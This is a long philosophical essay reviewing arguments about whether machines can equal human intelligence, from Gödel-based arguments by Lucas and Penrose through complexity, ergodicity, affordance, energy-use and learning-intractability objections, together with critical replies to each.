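Telling whether a system is consistent can be extremely hard. Koellner's example is the unsolved Riemann Hypothesis. It is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain test, which a computer can carry out for any particular number. Suppose someone adds the hypothesis to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. If it is false, some number fails the test, the system can prove that it fails, and the system is therefore inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent. So anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could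 tell whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Anyone who could do the same for every system could settle every problem of this form, which no computer can do. Lucas can't assume that people have this ability, because he would be assuming that they can do something no machine can.

Lucas later argued, in a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, that we should take a proposed model of the mind seriously only if its proposer will "warrant" that it is consistent. Once we know it is consistent, we know its Gödel sentence is true. This argument works against someone who presents a particular program and vouches for it. But a person can believe that some program describes human mathematical thinking without knowing which one, just as people knew that something in the body carried heredity long before they could read DNA. Gödel raised this possibility, and the philosopher Paul Benacerraf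 raised it again in 1967. If I am a machine but don't know my program, I can't write down my Gödel sentence. Even if someone gave me the program, it might be so long and strange that I couldn't tell whether it was consistent.

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, since they prove everything. Lucas replies that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, while people reject contradictions when they find them. He treats human inconsistencies as occasional malfunctions. But a system with a contradiction asserts everything only if it draws every conclusion that follows, and the contradiction could concern something people never think about. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was built into common-sense ways of thinking, turned out to be inconsistent. He says, no doubt correctly, that people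 would revise their mathematics if this happened again, but their willingness to revise it does not show that it is consistent now.

He still thinks that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, using informal arguments that no formal system can fully capture. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that formal systems can do more to establish their own consistency than people have supposed. He describes a procedure that takes any finite derivation in Peano Arithmetic and produces a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and he proves in Peano Arithmetic that the procedure always works. He considers this a proof of consistency in the original sense and says that it dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. His view goes against the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem, though he agrees that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove Gödel's own formula for consistency.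 A machine limited to Peano Arithmetic would therefore still fail Lucas's test, even if Artemov is right that it can justify trusting itself in another way.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a different objection in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it consistently, it is false. Everyone else can assert it consistently and can see why Lucas can't, but that doesn't mean they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. A defender of Lucas could reply that Whiteley's sentence is too much like "this sentence is false" to be true or false at all, whereas Gödel's is an ordinary statement about numbers. The example still shows that someone who can't assert a truth about himself, when others can, need not be a machine.

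### Gödel's weaker conclusion

Gödel did not think his theorems proved what Lucas later claimed. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve by proof, or both.

Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what an idealized human mind can prove, and that everything such a mind proves is true. The machine is then consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine cannot prove it. The mind can prove only what the machine can, so no human can ever prove the sentence either. The mind can avoid such unprovable truths only if no machine can prove exactly what it can.

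Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond human reason, but he did not claim to have proved either. He accepted that a machine might match human mathematical ability, in which case people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it proved was true.

Koellner turns this informal discussion into a formal system and deliberately makes generous assumptions about the idealized mind. It knows every truth of elementary logic, although most of them have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It also draws logical conclusions correctly, proves only truths and knows what it can prove. With these assumptions, Gödel's disjunction is a theorem. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved what the same assumptions imply about three claims that a person might make about minds and machines:

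| Claim | Is it consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealized mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine matches it | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows matches it | No (Reinhardt) |

A person can know that one of a thousand keys fits a lock without knowing which one. Similarly, an idealized mind could know that it was a machine without knowing which machine it was. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have had a good argument that a mind cannot know which machine it is, and mistaken it for an argument that a mind is not a machine. Since these assumptions seem to include everything that Lucas relies on, his argument needs a further assumption to succeed.

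The results concern an idealized mind that has unlimited time and makes no errors. Lucas needs this idealization because real people prove only finitely many theorems, and a computer could store all of those in a list. He then needs evidence that the idealized human has powers no machine has.

### Penrose's argument from "I am F"

Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded, in his later wording, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A sound algorithm proves only truths. Koellner's results support this conclusion if "knowably" means that the mathematicians can prove the algorithm sound. The results also allow for the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

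In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close this gap with an argument that does not depend on checking independently whether a machine is consistent. He reasons from "the assumption that I am F", in a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, a formal system that proves exactly what I can prove.
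2. I trust my own methods of proof, so on this supposition F proves only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the same supposition, F′ also proves only truths.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just deduced that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove whatever I can deduce from that supposition.
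6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

*Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* objects that a mathematician who reasons in general terms does not produce any particular Gödel sentence. Without knowing how the machine is built, the mathematician knows only that some true Gödel sentence exists for it. Penrose does not show that a machine would be unable to reach this much weaker conclusion too.

A more technical problem is that the argument applies truth and proof to statements that are themselves about truth and proof. Unrestricted rules for truth lead to contradictions in sentences such as "this sentence is not true", even without a supposition about machines. Richard Montague and others showed that natural rules for provability can also contradict one another when applied to sentences about provability. So the contradiction in step 6 might come from these rules and not from the supposition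 that I am F.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner reconstructs Penrose's argument in DTK, a system designed to handle such statements without contradiction, and finds that it is invalid there. He also proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute either of two claims, that the mind surpasses every machine and that there are truths no human can prove, although it does prove that at least one of them is true. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, concludes that no consistent theory can formalize Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. He finds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but considers the resulting argument intuitively implausible.

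The question is not entirely settled. Galvan (2021) argues that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if one interprets the formulas as statements of arithmetic. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes the logician John Burgess's observation that logicians who think the argument fallacious do not all agree on where the fallacy lies. This disagreement helps explain why Penrose has continued to defend the argument, though it is not evidence that the argument works.

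### A version for AI systems that people trust

A recent theorem brings the argument closer to practical AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, a record of successful tests or both.
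- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

One of their examples is checking whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. Suppose a system A does this and always returns an answer in a finite time. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A to check whether the program itself is well-behaved. If A's output is "well-behaved", the program loops for ever. If A's output is anything else, the program stops.

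If A answered "well-behaved", the answer would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it. The program therefore always stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and certify the program, but A cannot certify it without making the certificate false. A thus fails to reason at the human level by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or sometimes run for ever. In this version, the program receives another program P and a supposed record of A examining P. It checks every step of the record. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", the program runs P on the same input and puts "Not" in front of P's output. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, the program runs P only when P is sure to stop, so the program always stops too. Suppose there were a genuine record of A certifying this program as well-behaved.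 Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front. No output can satisfy that, so the program would never finish and A would have been wrong.

Another version concerns running time. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps if A is accurate. The program runs A on the question of whether the program will still be running after T steps, and stops if A outputs "yes". If A output "yes" early enough, the program would stop within T steps and A's answer would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. Even when T is a thousand trillion, a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan convert this into a problem about whether any path connects two points in a huge network.

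A system that gives the probability that a program will stop is also limited. Suppose such a system, A, always finishes, and any probability it gives is within 0.25 of the true one, but it can return "no answer" instead. Then there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but for which A always returns "no answer".

### Whether another machine, or a person in A's position, does better

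The person's proof assumes that A is accurate, a premise the theorem does not give A. A second machine, B, can take that premise as an axiom and easily carry out the rest of the proof, which is a few lines of elementary logic. B can then certify the program that A cannot, and B is right if A is accurate. Any person or machine outside A that assumes A is accurate therefore has this advantage over A.

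Panigrahy and Sharan consider training an improved system, A′, to solve the problem that defeated A, and correctly point out that a new program can then defeat A′. But the person who certifies the new program needs a new assumption, that A′ is accurate, and a third machine can make the same assumption. At every stage, the next machine can certify whatever the person can. People would have a real advantage if they could reliably tell which systems deserve trust, but Koellner's example of the Riemann Hypothesis gives reason to doubt that they can.

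A person can be in A's position too. Suppose Ann has a box with a button marked "this box will stop". If she presses the button within an hour, the box runs for ever, and otherwise it stops when the hour is up. If Ann never gives a wrong answer, she can't press the button, so everyone who trusts her can work out that the box will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, Ann is not a human-level reasoner at this task, since other people can prove an answer that she can't give.

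Ann can still whisper the right answer to a friend, because the box responds only to the button. To block every way she might give the answer, the box would have to contain a program that reproduced everything she might say. If such a program is possible, the theorem applies to Ann as it does to A, provided that she is accurate and others trust her. If it is impossible, the theorem does not apply to her, but someone would then have to show that human thinking can't be simulated, which the arguments from Gödel's theorem were supposed to establish. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate all AI systems from human reasoning, or to show that humans are strictly superior.

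Actual people escape the theorem more easily, by making mistakes. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes escapes it as well.

### Whether this is a limit peculiar to machines

A theoretical limit is specific to machines only if it applies to every possible machine, does not apply to humans and affects something that intelligence needs. No machine that a Turing machine can simulate can solve the halting problem. Gödel's theorem implies that if such a machine's mathematical assertions form a consistent system with enough arithmetic, there is a sentence it cannot prove. That sentence differs from one machine to another, and another machine can always prove it. Machines that no Turing machine can simulate, if they are possible, might not have either limit.

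The arguments do not show that humans are exempt from these limits. People have no general method for solving the halting problem, and they can know that a system's Gödel sentence is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Gödel's disjunction allows that the human mind surpasses every machine, but it also allows that the mind is a machine that can never prove certain mathematical truths.

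Whether the limit matters for intelligence depends on which ability people are supposed to have. If they could recognize every consistent system, they could settle the Riemann Hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and many other problems, and a machine without that ability would be at a serious disadvantage. Mathematicians show no sign of having it, but they can certify a program that someone designed to defeat a particular machine they trust. Lacking this narrower ability would seldom prevent a machine from achieving any other goal, and it could get the answer from a second machine.

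## Whether a mind can be modelled and run on a computer

Gödel's theorem leaves open whether a machine could match a human mind, but writing the program for such a machine might be impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that it is. They accept that the mind is physical and that brains obey the laws of physics, but they claim that no mathematics describes a brain well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does. They think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They also think engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

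### The argument from complex systems

Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

1. An AGI would have to be at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
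5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can build an AGI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Faster computers would not help, because running an inadequate model faster only produces wrong answers sooner. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. A swinging pendulum is close to a logic system. In a complex system, the parts influence one another, several forces act at once, energy flows in and out, and what a part does depends on its context. The system also evolves, so it has no fixed set of possible states. Every organism is complex in this sense, and so is turbulent water.

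Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies to the book at length in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He notes that the book describes complex systems as those that mathematics cannot model reliably enough for use in technology. That makes premise 4 true almost by definition, but premise 5 then needs much more support, because showing that the brain is intricate and always changing is no longer enough. He adds that the specialists on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite disagree with them and write that such systems are algorithmic.

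### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, express the mathematical core of the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the quantity's average over one very long history equals its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one die rolled a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice rolled once each. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time never settles on a value.

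They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, an average gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. The typical growth factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

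A player who starts with £100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players finish ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for most of the average.

An AI program that learns from examples adjusts itself to make few errors on them. Its error rate on those examples reliably predicts its later error rate only if later situations come from the same probability distribution. A program that learned to predict hospital admissions from ten years without an epidemic might do badly when one arrives. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are always changing like this, so no set of examples can be adequate.

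Yet a short program can model the gamble completely. Run enough times, it gives the right average, typical result and share of winners. The only mistake to avoid is inferring one player's future from the average over all players, and people make that mistake too. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to stand for real complex systems, which in their view lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the lack of patterns, and a process can be non-ergodic and still have them.

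The point about distributions also doesn't show that anything is impossible. A learning program loses its guarantee of doing well when the world changes, but it may still do well. Most people who learned to drive in Leeds manage to drive in Naples, though they have no guarantee either.

### The reply from physics

If a computer can simulate any finite physical system, and a brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can simulate a brain. This reply uses the physical Church-Turing thesis, which Landgrebe and Smith state in Deutsch's version, where a universal quantum computer does the simulating. Quantum mechanics describes how the brain's state changes over time, and the computer calculates that change to any desired accuracy. Connected to a keyboard, the simulation would answer questions as the person would. On the working definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals,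 it would be about as intelligent as the person, whether or not it had any experiences.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's three objections is that the physical thesis is a conjecture, and that physics has accurate models only of artificial or highly idealized situations. They are right that nobody has proved the thesis, so it is not proof that AGI is possible. But their doubts do not show that a computer can't simulate a brain.

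Landgrebe and Smith also object that a simulation would need the equations and initial state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They claim that people can't get all this, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if people had it.

Nobody can get this data today, and perhaps nobody ever will. But enough data would remove the obstacle, so it is not a limit in principle. Landgrebe and Smith say their view is compatible with the possibility in principle of simulating a brain, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to perpetual motion. Intelligence also probably does not depend on so much detail. Every breath and every meal changes a person's molecules, but the person stays about as intelligent as before. A model could presumably leave most of the detail out, although nobody knows how much.

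Their remaining objection is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what an open environment will do. That is true, but the original brain can't predict it either. If a simulated engineer responds to floods exactly as the real engineer would, the simulation copes with them equally well.

Some defenders of AGI argue from mathematics instead of physics, citing a theorem that a large enough neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, does not cover inputs outside the range, and assumes a fixed function to match. These points are correct. The theorem removes one reason a network might be unable to behave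 intelligently, but it does not establish whether anyone can find a network that does.

### Whether a machine has to copy the brain

Premise 2, that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the brain, is much easier to attack. Rapaport says a machine simulates what a person does if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates the person if it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild doing long multiplication but doesn't emulate the child, because it works in binary and follows different steps.

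According to Rapaport, most AI researchers want only the results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. Brains also differ between people, so an exact copy would have to be of one particular person's brain, whereas an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability. Even Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI includes a machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, regardless of how it works inside.

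Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI later in their book, but Rapaport thinks they take for granted that intelligence and the nervous system are the same thing. One question AI research is trying to answer is whether intelligence needs a nervous system. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

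Rapaport also questions what "cannot" means in premise 4. It could mean that people know of no mathematics that would fully model complex systems, or that no such mathematics could exist. The halting problem is impossible in the stronger sense, because it has been proved that no program can solve it. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger sense too, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They argue instead that the necessary mathematics would be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that distinguished physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought it would never come. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason, since well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but nobody has named a law that rules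 out AGI.

An incomplete model of the brain might be enough, even if a complete one is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. But human drivers act on a partial picture of the road and sometimes crash, so a car that crashed less often would be a better driver even if it were imperfect. Rapaport thinks that a model must leave things out. For example, a balloonist who tried to track every atom of the gas could never fly.

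Rapaport's reply undermines the claim that AGI is impossible, but it does not establish that AGI is possible. A partial model might be good enough for driving but not for running a school. Researchers would need experiments to find out how good a partial model has to be and whether people can build one that good.

### Whether brains escape the problem

Brains learn from a limited past and then have to act in a world that keeps changing. If machines fail for that reason, people should too. Landgrebe and Smith say people don't, because the brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. But they also hold that the brain is an ordinary physical system, so something about how it works must let it cope. Their argument requires that no computer could cope as well, however it worked.

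A brain may cope with a situation it has never met because the situation resembles earlier ones in some respect. Someone can make tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, because kettles, taps and cupboards are much alike everywhere. In that case, there are patterns for a machine to learn too. If the situation resembles nothing that came before, it is hard to see how the brain could do better than guess. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains use patterns that no mathematics can express. That would distinguish brains from machines, but it is a further claim, and the definition of non-ergodicity does not support it.

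The claim that brains have no preparation is also exaggerated, since each has had years of childhood and inherits a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. And people often respond badly to what is new to them, as in financial crises and the first weeks of an epidemic.

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed and was not in their training data. They also concede that current models show measurable, if more modest, ability on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. This counts against the idea that new material defeats machines altogether, but it doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, since such tests may still be very different from the open world.

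### Whether a program can find uses that nobody has listed

Some biologists and philosophers have tried to identify what organisms have that computers lack. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object lets a particular creature do. For example, a coffee mug lets a person drink from it, a rodent hide behind it and an insect land on it (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022, *Computational models of affordance for robotics*).

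Roli and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, or uses for objects, because an intelligent creature has to improvise. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A coat hanger can hold a coat, unblock a drain or toast a marshmallow, and people will keep finding other uses. They infer that no algorithm can handle affordances, and therefore that no system equivalent to a Turing machine can be an AGI, even if it controls a robot.

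One of their examples is a riddle that pairs numbers with totals. People who treat it as algebra find no simple rule. Each total is the number of closed loops in the digits' shapes, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. Solving the riddle requires seeing the digits as drawings rather than quantities, and Roli and colleagues do not regard this insight as following an algorithm.

A program doesn't need a list of every use of a coat hanger to find a new one, though plausibly nobody could write such a list. Given some measure of success, a robot could try objects in different ways and record what worked. *Emergence of Organisms* describes a case that helps to show this, although it does so to explain how affordances arise. A robot sweeps a floor that has bumps near the charging sockets. It hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it now reaches the sockets faster. If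 its program recorded which movements led to quick recharging, it could learn to head for the bumps, even though no programmer had thought of a use for dents.

Roli and colleagues could object that someone still had to choose the robot's sensors and its measure of success. The robot can never notice a feature that its sensors don't register. But human senses are limited too. Everything a person sees reaches the brain through a limited number of nerve fibres, and people discovered radio waves only by building instruments. People can't find every use of a coat hanger either. This would be a limit peculiar to machines only if people could find new uses that no machine could find, and the impossibility of a complete list doesn't show that they can.

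Roboticists have assumed that affordances are computable. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robotic and biological systems for handling objects, proposes a design that would learn to recognize new uses for objects from its own experience of touching and moving them. According to the review, the insights involved "must be computable from the structure of such memories". This contradicts Roli and colleagues, but it is a premise of the proposal, not a result. Roli and colleagues also say that an organism's actions come partly from its own internal organization. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that a trained language model also has an internal history, stored in gigabytes of numbers that training has adjusted.

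### Whether a machine needs goals of its own

The commenter's reply doesn't address the other half of the biologists' case, which is about goals. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas algorithms cannot. A bacterium dies if it stops rebuilding the parts that keep it going, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a spreadsheet.

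Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use this to explain how organisms decide what to pay attention to. An organism lives in a "large world", where problems are vague and most of what happens doesn't matter to it. Before it can reason about anything, it has to pick out what is relevant. An algorithm works in a "small world", where a programmer has already turned everything into well-defined symbols. Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance depends on having goals, and that real goals come only from the constant danger of dying, so the problem of relevance never arises for an algorithm.

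They also reject the physical Church-Turing thesis as a view of nature, partly because a process that a computer can simulate need not be a computation itself. That reason is correct, but it matters less for intelligence than it may seem. If a simulation of a mathematician proved new theorems, the theorems would be real even if her brain had never computed anything.

The argument about goals explains agency, or acting on one's own behalf, better than it explains ability. A chess program has nothing at stake, yet it beats people who badly want to win. It also selects which lines of play to examine, using a goal that someone gave it. Picking out what matters in a hospital or a war is much harder than in chess, but a separate argument is needed to show that a goal supplied by someone else can't guide attention there.

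Engineers might also try to build a machine that repaired itself and had to find its own energy. Jaeger and colleagues say that a motive imposed from outside only mimics real motivation. If somebody made an artificial thing that truly manufactured itself, the researchers could call it an organism and not a machine. Lucas similarly said that a device that could answer its own Gödel question would have a mind and so would no longer be a machine. Neither definition rules out building such a device.

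### Replacing neurons one by one

If people learn which processes in the brain produce intelligence, the next question is whether the same processes could run in silicon. Substrate independence is the claim that the same thinking could run on different physical materials, as the same word processor runs on different makes of computer. A well-known argument for this claim is based on a thought experiment in which a brain is replaced a little at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers has used the argument in discussing whether minds could be moved into computers.

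In a thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they and the person behave as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one at a time, and the person's behaviour stays the same throughout. Once all 86 billion neurons have been replaced, the person has a silicon brain and can still do everything he or she could do at the start.

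Chalmers is mainly interested in whether such a person would still be conscious. The argument is simpler for intelligence, because a person who still behaves the same way plainly keeps the same abilities. The difficulty is the assumption that a chip can do everything a neuron does that affects the rest of the brain. Neurons release and respond to chemicals, and they grow and lose connections. A chip that only passed on electrical pulses would soon change how the person learned, and perhaps how they felt and decided. Someone who doubts that silicon can do what brain tissue does will doubt that the first replacement works, so the thought experiment alone should not persuade them.

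Jaeger is among the doubters. His paper *The Cyborg Myth* argues that people can't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time, according to the notes for a podcast episode in which he discussed it, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that machines can't be intelligent. A part that doesn't fit into a living brain might work well in a machine built from such parts.

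### Whether energy and chemistry matter

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asks whether running human thinking on another material is feasible, setting aside whether it is possible in principle. She credits Paul Thagard with an earlier argument of this kind, based on the energy that thinking takes. Even if thinking is computation and any material could in theory carry it out, other materials might need so much energy that nobody could ever do it.

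By Chirimuuta's definition, what a system does is practically independent of its material if there is a formal description of the system that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material and that accounts for everything the system is known to be able to do. Today's artificial neural networks, considered as models of brain areas, are feasible to implement, but they don't account for everything those areas are known to do because they leave out the brain's chemistry. A model that included every relevant molecule might, but it would take far too much computing to run.

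She expects no description of the brain to meet both, and her reason is evolutionary. If a person signals with an arm that can only be up or down, each position carries one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits, but the code is harder to transfer to something like a lamp that is only on or off. Energy was scarce throughout the evolution of brains, so Chirimuuta argues that natural selection must have favoured codes that exploit whatever living cells happen to do. Digital engineers instead use fans and other equipment to keep properties like temperature from affecting the calculation, which is why the same program can run on many machines.

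This is good evidence that brains use their chemistry to process information, but it is less clear how much of that chemistry a machine would need to reproduce. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about this, and mentions a greatly simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She also says that nobody has yet worked out whether simulating the chemistry would merely need more energy than people have now or would need resources on a cosmic scale. Only a need for cosmic-scale resources would come close to ruling out the simulation permanently.

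Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, defends the older view that computation doesn't depend on any particular material. She argues that the properties of brain tissue affect how the brain carries out a computation, but that the computation itself is a formal pattern that other things could also carry out. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that the brain carries out such a pattern, and that even if it does, being able to run it elsewhere means little if that would take a data centre the size of Asia. They are largely answering different questions, Drayson about limits in principle and Chirimuuta about limits of resources.

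The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the view that neurons have to compete for energy and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. The LessWrong post *questioning computationalism* answers that a program can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades by letting candidate solutions compete and copying the winners. If scarcity matters because of what it makes neurons do, the simulation can include it, for example by limiting a simulated neuron's supply of sugar. This doesn't settle Chirimuuta's question of how many resources a sufficiently detailed simulation would need.

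She concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. By "human-like" she means with the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved through something close to the brain's own methods. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have, or may one day have, "an alien form of information processing" that people may want to call intelligence. Rees's prediction that machines will outthink people requires only a machine of that kind.

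## Whether human-level ability can be learned from data

Most AI systems now learn from examples. Engineers build a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network's output fits the data, such as text that people have written. Even if some program could match a human mind, training might never find it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it would take an astronomical amount of time and data, even if human thinking is a form of computation.

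### Why some solvable problems are out of reach

Quanta Magazine (2023) illustrates intractability with sudoku. Anyone can check a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Completing the grid takes longer, because a solver usually has to try many possibilities. A grid with 51 blank cells can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, or about 4.6 × 10⁴⁸. People can solve such puzzles quickly by ruling out most of these possibilities, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as the grids get larger.

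Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the size multiplies the number of steps by four if a method takes n² steps, but squares it if the method takes 2ⁿ steps, so a thousand steps become a million.

P is the class of problems that are tractable in this sense, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P and NP were the same, some algorithm would make it easy to solve enormous sudoku puzzles, break the best encryption and prove theorems automatically. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

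An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. If P and NP differ, no method can quickly solve every sudoku of every size, but a newspaper puzzle may take only five minutes.

Learning from examples can also be intractable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that it would be easy with infinite computing power. If the program's length and running time are limited, even a finite computer could eventually find the best program by trying them all. A proof that learning is intractable therefore shows that it can require too much computation to be practical, not that it is impossible in principle.

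### The theorem about learning human behaviour

To make the problem precise, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples from data with no errors or irrelevant details. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia can only store a program up to a certain length, but a program that behaves like a person must exist, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a computation.

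They also set a very low target. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the ones that people might show in situation s. Ingenia needs a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from the source. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice is human-like. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

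Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and people might show 10 of them in each situation. A program that picks at random is then human-like 1 per cent of the time. If situations take n = 100 bits to describe and the required margin over chance is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to be human-like only 1.01 per cent of the time. The learning method doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no method can reach this target in polynomial time.

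The proof uses a problem in which a source produces strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program predicted the new labels better than chance, that would show that the labels follow a rule. If the method failed repeatedly, the labels would almost certainly not follow one. This test would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

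Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They think that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also argue that dividing the work would not help. If separate systems could quickly learn language, perception and reasoning, and engineers could quickly combine them, then the whole could be learned quickly too, which the theorem rules out.

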